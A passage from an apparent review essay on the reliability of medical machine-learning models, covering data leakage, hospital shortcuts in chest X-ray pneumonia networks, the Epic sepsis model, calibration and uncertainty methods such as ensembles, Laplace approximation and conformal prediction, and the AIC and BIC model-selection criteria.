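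Some evidence suggests that larger networks do not always overfit more. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), widening a network did no harm even on small samples of digit images, although more training data still gave lower errors. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, add that the error peak should not appear when builders regularise properly, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early. But Li and Liu find older methods easier to regularise than deep networks when there are few patients and many measurements, a situation that some newer methods, such as entropic learning, are designed for. The evidence strongly supports Premise 2 as a claim about small datasets, but gives little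 support for blaming the number of weights.

### Leakage

A test set will expose ordinary overfitting if it is separate from the training data and resembles the cases the model will be used on. Leakage breaks one of these conditions. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data.

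Suppose a researcher measures 5,000 blood markers in 100 patients, and none of the markers has anything to do with the disease. About a dozen will show a correlation stronger than 0.3 with the diagnosis by chance. If the researcher picks out these markers and only then sets aside some patients for testing, the markers will seem to work on the test patients too, because those patients' data were used to select them. The markers will be useless for anyone else. This is a form of leakage. Leakage can also come from an input that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Another study put images from the same patients in both the training and the test data.

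They found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that had identified such errors in a total of 294 papers. They then checked research on predicting civil wars, where political scientists believed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. Because of leakage, none of the papers in their review that made this claim could be reproduced. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old regressions. Leakage had inflated the regressions' scores as well, but apparently less. The higher accuracy that persuades a hospital to accept a black box may therefore not exist. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, still lists leakage as a recurring problem.

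### Shortcut learning in chest X-rays

A model can also score well by using a cue that accompanies the disease in the available data but has little to do with the disease itself. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana data for external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

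| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two together, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the two were tested separately. The difference arises because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so knowing where an X-ray comes from helps a lot in predicting its label. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

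Another network, trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

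To test whether pneumonia networks exploit such clues, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from these hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks were using a patient's hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

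The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The score of 0.815 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. That score was still the highest of the three from Indiana, so pooling data from the hospitals may have improved the network, even though it also made the internal test score far too high.

The network had almost seven million weights, but it was not overfitted in the usual sense, because it still worked on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai. A hospital also cannot avoid the problem simply by training a network on its own patients. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

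### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, that networks trained on the same data often learn a shortcut to different degrees, so a shortcut often doesn't come from the data alone. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. The data do not contain enough information to single out one of these models, so the result depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's random starting weights.

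D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of how well it would do on the pixelated ones.

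They found the same problem in medicine. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could have received either network, because their calibration on the familiar cameras would not have revealed the difference.

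Another experiment used 15 networks that predicted kidney injury from the records of US veterans. Doctors tend to order extra blood tests, often at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test carries information about risk. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed tests that the diagnosis did not require, performance fell and the networks' scores varied more. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions in response, but mostly on different occasions. This makes premise 4 look worse, because a single team can produce two networks that disagree about patients by running the same program twice.

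The problem also occurs in simpler models, including one from medical genomics. It may be possible to fix without losing accuracy. In a preliminary test, a kidney network that was not given the time of day scored just as well on ordinary test data. But someone has to know that this input is dangerous before they can remove it.

### Reusing a test set

When researchers compare many models on one test set and report the best score, that score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 models would each be right for 80% of all patients, and a researcher tests them on the same 100 people. Chance moves each score by about four percentage points, so if the models' errors are unrelated, the best model will score about 87%. With 10,000 people, the best model would score less than 81%.

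Builders of image-recognition networks had used the same public test sets for years, and people feared that much of their progress came from tuning networks to those tests. Recht and colleagues checked this by collecting new photographs to match a standard test set called CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 percentage points. However, newer networks with higher scores on the old photographs tended to lose less, whereas networks merely tuned to the old test would be expected to lose more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the likelier cause was slight differences between the old and new photographs. Reuse thus seems to have done less harm than people feared, at least on large public test sets, but this gives little reassurance about a clinical study with a test set of 91 infants.

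### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

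*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression, the type of model that critics of neural networks usually recommend instead. It was still a black box to its users in one sense, because it was proprietary.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the way Epic had defined the outcome. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. It also used antibiotics as an input, which is like predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs. Singh attributed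 the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic's second version is a more complex model that adds up many small decision trees. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version reached AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. So the less interpretable model generalised better, although Epic had also improved the outcome definition and each health system had tuned the new model to its own past patients. The new version still produces many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August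 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Remedies

Regularisation and pretraining (training a network on a large general dataset before the medical one) are the usual defences against overfitting, but they offer less protection against shortcuts. Zech and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, penalised large weights and stopped training early. But they decided when to stop by measuring performance on patients from the training hospitals, where the shortcut worked. Pretraining doesn't remove underspecification either. When D'Amour and colleagues used a larger network pretrained on far more photographs, accuracy on pixelated images rose from 19.7% to 55.5%. But on images with altered contrast, accuracy still varied about 19 times as much between copies of this network as it did on ordinary images.

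Reporting standards make it easier to see whether a test was fair. TRIPOD+AI lists what a study of a clinical prediction model should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge such a study's risk of bias. Both cover regression models as well as machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers argue, point by point, that their results do not depend on leakage. Such a form can't improve a model, but a question about which inputs are legitimate might have drawn attention to the antibiotic data in Epic's model.

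External validation is the most direct remedy, but many models still lack it. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, finds that early-warning models for sepsis often perform promisingly but have not been externally validated. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients. The loss in accuracy varies widely between models. TREWS, another sepsis model, went from an AUC of 0.97 in internal testing to 0.88 in a prospective study at five hospitals. Epic's second version lost little or nothing compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 the company had reported. But the score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a threshold that works at one hospital could fail badly at another.

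Even a model that passes external validation everywhere may depend on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but miss the patients in the emergency department who have not yet been treated.

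## What a network's probabilities mean and how its uncertainty is measured

Most networks that classify patients or images learn by minimising the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the likelihood. For the two patients in the earlier example, the likelihood was 0.18, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.18 = 1.71. Minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation, as in logistic regression. The assumption in premise 3 that the set-up of a network is not probabilistic is therefore mistaken.

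Training on squared error is also maximum likelihood if each outcome y is assumed to equal the network's output f plus normally distributed noise with a fixed variance s². The log-likelihood of a case is then a constant minus (y − f)² / (2s²), so the smallest total squared error gives the highest likelihood. Normal noise may be a suitable assumption for a blood value, but it is not for death, which can only be 0 or 1. A network trained on deaths with squared error still estimates a probability. If a patient's true risk is p and the network outputs q, the expected squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p.

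With more than two possible answers, a network usually produces one raw number, or logit, for each answer and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With two answers, this is the function σ from logistic regression, applied to the difference between the logits.

A network can therefore give the probability of an outcome, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that this is impossible. But the probability may be badly wrong. Because it is a single figure, it also doesn't show whether another network that fits the training data equally well would estimate a much higher or lower risk for the same patient.

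### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose a network predicts a 90% risk of dying for each of 100 patients, and 75 of them die. The gap is 15 percentage points, about five times what chance would typically produce in a group of this size.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

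ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed_b − predicted_b|

If the same network gives another 300 patients a 10% risk and 36 of them die (12%), the ECE is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.25 percentage points. This average understates the 15-point gap for the high-risk patients. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggest looking at the largest gap instead when reliable probabilities are essential. When there are many possible answers, researchers often compute the ECE only for the probability of the network's top answer, called its confidence.

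A model can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gave all 400 patients a 27.75% risk of death would be perfectly calibrated, since 111 of them died, but it could not help anyone decide whom to treat.

### Overconfidence in older and newer networks

Studies from around 2005 found that networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities for yes/no questions. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the much larger networks of 2017. On photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a more accurate 110-layer network. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or when they reduced the penalty on large weights.

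They offer a plausible explanation. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%. In one phase of training, errors on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose. Overfitting can therefore make a network's probabilities less reliable even as its answers improve, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

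This finding applied to one generation of networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested newer image-recognition models and found that the most recent were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier designs relied on.

A newer design doesn't guarantee good calibration on medical data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested recent networks on photographs of the retina. One general-purpose network had an ECE of 4.5 percentage points for diabetic eye disease, 17.1 for glaucoma and 25.7 for age-related macular degeneration.

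The training method probably explains some of this. Jebeli and colleagues used class weights, which make each case of a rarer class count for more. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and training counts each sick patient nine times as much as a healthy one. For someone whose true risk is 10%, the output that minimises the weighted loss is then 50%. Class weights are a common way to keep a network from missing cases of a rare disease, but the weighted loss no longer corresponds to the likelihood of the real patient data, so the outputs need correcting before anyone reads them as risks.

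### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks give their most extreme probabilities for inputs unlike anything in their training data. The small alarm network from the section on rule extraction shows how this happens. Suppose it gives the probability of an emergency as σ(h₁ − h₂ − 0.2) and all its training inputs lay between 0 and 1. If both inputs equal t, and t is above 0.5, the logit is 2t − 1.2. At t = 1 the probability is 69%. At t = 3, which might well be a typing error or a measurement in the wrong unit, it is 99.2%, and at t = 10 it is above 99.9999%.

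Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this happens in nearly all ReLU networks. As an input moves away from the origin along almost any straight line, the network's units eventually stop switching on or off. From there on, every logit changes linearly, so the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing and the confidence approaches 100%. Logistic regression has the same fault because its log-odds are linear everywhere, so this is not a reason to prefer it to a network.

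The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover X-rays, whose pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues still found that networks can give very confident predictions for meaningless images, and they reduced the problem by training networks to give equal probabilities to all answers on images of random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class that gets most of the probability when an input is far from the training data. A simple range check would catch a mistyped blood pressure. An X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital is harder to catch, because it may look much like the training images and still differ enough to cause a wrong prediction.

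### Noise and ignorance

A predicted risk of 50% can mean that half of all such patients die, or that the training data contained no such patients. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, and the second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that doctors have to accept and manage aleatoric uncertainty, but can respond to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data, asking an expert or not relying on the automated prediction.

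The standard way to separate noise from ignorance starts with several networks that all fit the data and measures their uncertainty with entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The entropy of the networks' average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the entropies of their individual predictions counts as noise, and the remainder, which is positive only if the networks disagree, counts as ignorance.

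| Patient | Predictions | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All networks give 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | Half give 5%, half give 95% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

Several recent papers dispute this division. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. People usually want to know how much uncertainty would remain if they had unlimited data. The noise term above only estimates this, and the estimate can be very poor.

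*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample, adapted here to a medical setting. A coin has been tossed and the result hidden. All the training data come from hospital A, where outcomes are random and unrelated to the coin. At hospital B, every outcome matches the coin. Someone predicting an outcome at hospital B is completely uncertain, and the formula counts all of this uncertainty as ignorance, which textbooks define as the part that more data would remove. But a million more patients from hospital A would remove none of it, while one patient from hospital B would remove all of it. Real cases are rarely this extreme, but a hospital with a new type of scanner may be in a similar position if all the training images came from old ones.

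*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that it makes no sense to call uncertainty reducible without naming the resource that would reduce it, such as more data, a larger model or longer training. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, point out that the formula also counts shared errors as noise. If a researcher fits straight lines to a curved relationship, all the lines will be wrong in much the same way, and the misfit will look like random scatter.

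The two measures also fail to separate noise from ignorance in practice. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), measures of noise and measures of ignorance have performed about equally well, both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between human labellers. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments in which the noise measures were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A doctor can still usefully ask whether more information would settle a case, but shouldn't rely on these two measures for the answer.

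### Temperature scaling

The easiest way to improve a network's probabilities is to divide all its logits by one number, called the temperature. In a yes/no model, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 95%. A temperature of 2 reduces the logit to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The builder keeps the weights fixed and chooses the temperature that maximizes the likelihood of the validation data.

Temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second and never changes which answer the network ranks first. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%, and it often did better than more flexible corrections. One of those corrections had so many parameters that it overfitted the validation data and raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%.

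A single temperature cannot correct a network that is too confident about some patients and not confident enough about others. In a yes/no model, it also leaves predictions of 50% unchanged, so it cannot undo the effect of class weights. Platt scaling, which replaces each logit z with az + b, can undo it because b shifts all the logits. Both methods assume that future patients will resemble the validation patients. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease networks differed clearly in calibration only on a new camera. They would probably have received almost the same temperature, which could not have been right for both on that camera.

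### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

To build a deep ensemble, a team trains the same network several times, often five, from different random starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. If one member puts a patient's risk at 99% and another puts it at 61%, the average is 80%, so the ensemble is less confident where its members disagree. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on medical imaging, notes that the method needs no special layers or loss functions. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles consistently beat other methods when new data differ from the training data.

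The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation it requires. *QUTCC* (2025) points out that an ensemble of n networks needs n rounds of training, and n runs for every new case. The method also fails when all the members make the same mistake. If five networks all learned to recognise the hospital instead of the pneumonia, as Zech and colleagues' networks did, they could agree and all be wrong. Young proves that in some settings the disagreement between members shrinks to zero while real ignorance remains, and that in others it only reflects the size the builder chose for the random starting weights.

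Retraining from new random weights also doesn't show how much a prediction depends on which patients happened to be in the study. Researchers can measure this with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the training patients, allowing repeats, then train a network on it, and do this perhaps 200 times. The spread of the networks' predictions for a patient gives the interval that Ayer and colleagues said was hard to obtain. If one patient's predicted risk ranges from 5% to 40%, a doctor should not put much weight on a single figure of 15%. Among clinical prediction models in general, not just networks, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* finds that most published models give only a single figure for each patient, although many come from datasets too small to give stable predictions.

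Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train. Dropout is a form of regularisation that switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run each patient's data through the network many times, say 50, with different units switched off each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures its uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, this approximates averaging the predictions of all the networks that fit the data.

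The approximation is often poor. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* reports that Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate ignorance, and that researchers generally consider ensembles and Laplace methods better calibrated. One reason is that the spread depends on the share of units the builder chose to switch off, which need not be related to how many patients the network learned from. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that outline structures in medical images, reports that the method also tends to mark large areas as somewhat uncertain instead of picking out the errors.

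### Laplace and other Bayesian approximations

A Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result gives the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction is the average of the network's predictions over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. With little data, many different networks remain plausible, so the average is less extreme.

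Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of realistic size, so builders approximate it. In variational inference, they pick a simple family of distributions and adjust its settings until it resembles the posterior as closely as possible. The Laplace approximation can be added to a network after ordinary training:

1. The builder trains the network as usual and keeps the best weights.
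2. The builder measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from these values.
3. A normal distribution centred on the best weights then stands in for the posterior. It is wide in directions where the fit hardly changes and narrow where it changes quickly.
4. For each patient, this gives the logit a mean m and a variance v, and the predicted probability is approximately σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

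With m = 3, the probability is 95% if v is 0 and 81% if v is 8. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability by about as much as v = 8 does, but v differs from patient to patient and is usually larger for unusual ones. Far from the training data, m grows in proportion to the distance, but v can grow with the square of the distance. The fraction then levels off, so the confidence no longer has to approach 100%, although it may still be too high.

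The full calculation needs a matrix with one row and one column per weight. This is easy for Wu and colleagues' 351 weights, but for the nearly seven million weights in Zech and colleagues' network, the matrix would have almost 50 trillion entries. Builders therefore often apply the method only to the last layer. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites work in which this gave calibration competitive with ensembles and required negligible extra computation. But the last-layer version treats all the earlier layers as exactly known, so if those layers have learned a shortcut, the calculation will not reveal it. Even the full version considers only networks close to the one that training found. Builders can also use the approximation to estimate the marginal likelihood, which they use to choose between models.

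### Split conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees how often a network will be right. Split conformal prediction does, provided that future patients resemble a set of calibration patients. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure. With 99 calibration patients it works like this:

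1. The builder runs 99 patients with known diagnoses, none of them used in training, through the finished network.
2. Each patient gets a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. The builder sorts the scores and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score would be 0.70 or less, and therefore every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

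If the network gives a patient an 85% probability of pneumonia, 10% of heart failure and 5% of a blood clot, the set contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 45%, 35% and 20%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% probability of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how well it performs, but a worse network produces larger sets. The method requires one extra run of the network for each calibration patient, and those patients can't be used for training.

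The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. With any one sample of 99 patients, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tested several methods on pulse-sensor signals, warns that methods based on long-run frequencies may be inaccurate when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

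The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 93% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 63% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee even though the sets miss the right diagnosis for 37% of the smaller group. A hospital can fix this by calibrating each group separately, if it knows which groups matter and has enough patients in each. With fewer than nine calibration patients in a group, no finite threshold can guarantee 90%.

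If the population changes, the argument about ranks no longer applies. For example, if the smaller group grew from a tenth of patients to half, coverage would fall to 78%, even if the network did as well as before within each group. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes two remedies. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new population. This works if the builder can estimate how much more common each type of patient has become, and if patients with the same inputs still have the same risks. Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the sets after a miss and shrinks them after a success. This requires the hospital to learn the correct diagnoses soon enough to keep up with the change.

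### Comparisons on medical data

Jebeli and colleagues compared most of these methods on more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets. They also tried test-time augmentation, which averages the network's results over 20 slightly altered copies of each image. The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, for their general-purpose network.

| Method | Macular degeneration | Diabetic eye disease | Glaucoma |
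|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 25.7 | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 26.4 | 4.4 | 17.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 27.0 | 4.4 | 16.4 |
| Test-time augmentation | 18.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Dropout and ensembles made almost no difference to calibration. Augmentation improved it a lot for two diseases but slightly worsened it for the third. In a network pretrained on retinal images, augmentation also reduced the AUC for macular degeneration from 0.883 to 0.810. A training loss designed to improve calibration made it worse for all three diseases.

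The comparison put dropout and ensembles at a disadvantage because Jebeli and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network. The predictions of an ensemble's members could therefore differ little, and dropout affected only that layer. Ensembles might have done better if each network had been trained separately in full.

Conformal prediction gave the most consistent results. With a target of 90%, its sets of possible answers contained the correct one in 86% to 95% of cases for every disease, network and method. But Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically examine the sets' coverage in different groups of patients or their size. Size matters because, in a yes/no problem, a set that contains both answers is always right but gives a doctor no information.

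In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, the sets contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases where the network's top answer was wrong. High coverage makes such a figure almost inevitable. If a network's top answer is right for 70 of 100 patients and its sets contain the right answer for 94, then the sets must contain it for at least 24 of the 30 patients the network gets wrong. The patient-level examples are more informative. For one breast cancer, the set held three labels that differed on the tumour's HER2 status, which affects treatment. This suggested that the patient needed another test before doctors chose a treatment.

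### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

Better uncertainty estimates help patients only if someone uses them to make better decisions. The clearest evidence that people can do this comes from a randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues, in which 450 members of the public identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and others saw conformal sets, which contained the correct answer about as often as the top three but were smaller on average. People gave more correct answers with conformal sets than with the top three in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% compared with 55.4%.

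However, the participants were not experts, and in two of the three tasks the model alone was more accurate than people who used its sets. The model was right 67.2% of the time in the emotion task. When the model was bad at recognising a type of object, its sets tended to make people worse at recognising it too.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is unclear how people should best use a prediction set. With a calibrated probability, a doctor who considers missing a disease nine times as bad as treating a healthy person should treat whenever the risk is above 10%. A set that contains both "disease" and "no disease" does not show whether the risk is 5% or 60%.

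Studies of health professionals have mostly measured trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines a network had drawn on spinal scans. When they also saw where the network was uncertain, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the physicians did not miss more errors as a result. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* found that pharmacists who saw an uncertainty plot trusted a pill-recognition program more by the end of the experiment, but their average trust over the whole experiment was not significantly higher.

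*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that accuracy across 227 radiologists rose only from 90.09% to 90.61% when they saw a model's predictions for chest X-rays. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence in their own judgments better matched their accuracy gained more from the model. The experiment did not compare predictions with and without uncertainty, but it suggests that the doctor's calibration matters as well as the network's.

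Telling users how uncertain a model is does not always help them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which showing a model's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the model. In another experiment, cautious wording made people accept fewer of a model's answers but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that clinicians often find displayed uncertainty hard to interpret and may ignore it.

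A hospital can also use uncertainty without displaying it, by letting a program handle the clear cases and sending the rest to a doctor. How well this works depends heavily on the disease. With the best method for their general-purpose network, Jebeli and colleagues could have left 60.8% of the glaucoma images to the program while keeping its error rate at 5%. With simple confidence scores, the share would have been 43.7%, and with disagreement within the ensemble, 17.5%. For diabetic eye disease, no combination of network and method they tested could have handled more than 6% of the images at that error rate.

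## AIC and BIC and their use on small networks

Premise 4 holds that no accepted criterion determines which inputs and what size of network the data support. For simpler models, statisticians have used such criteria for half a century. An information criterion combines a model's fit to its training data with a penalty for complexity, and the statistician picks the model with the lowest score. The best known are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz (1978) introduced in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*:

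AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

BIC = −2ℓ + k ln n

Here ℓ is the highest log-likelihood the model can reach on the training data, k is its number of parameters and n is the number of cases.

AIC and BIC do not need validation data, so a study with few patients can use all of them for fitting. Both scores can also be used to decide whether to drop an input. In a logistic regression fitted to 500 patients, an extra input adds one coefficient. Under AIC, the input is worth keeping if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, and under BIC, if it raises it by more than 3.1 (half of ln 500). In a network with three hidden units, the same input adds three weights, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by three times as much.

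### Where AIC's penalty comes from

AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. The training log-likelihood is too optimistic an estimate, because the same data served to choose the parameters. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, splits this optimism into three parts by comparing the fitted parameters with the ideal ones, meaning those that would predict new data best:

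1. On the training data, the fitted parameters beat the ideal ones by about k/2 on average.
2. The ideal parameters do equally well on training data and new data on average, so this part is zero.
3. On new data, the fitted parameters fall short of the ideal ones by about k/2 on average.

The total is about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. Subtracting k from ℓ and multiplying by −2 gives AIC.

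Estimating a single mean shows why each half appears. Suppose n blood values vary around an unknown mean μ with a variance of 1, and the estimate is their average, ȳ. On the training values, the log-likelihood is higher at ȳ than at μ by n(ȳ − μ)²/2. Since (ȳ − μ)² averages 1/n, this difference averages one half. On n new values, the log-likelihood is lower at ȳ than at μ, also by one half on average.

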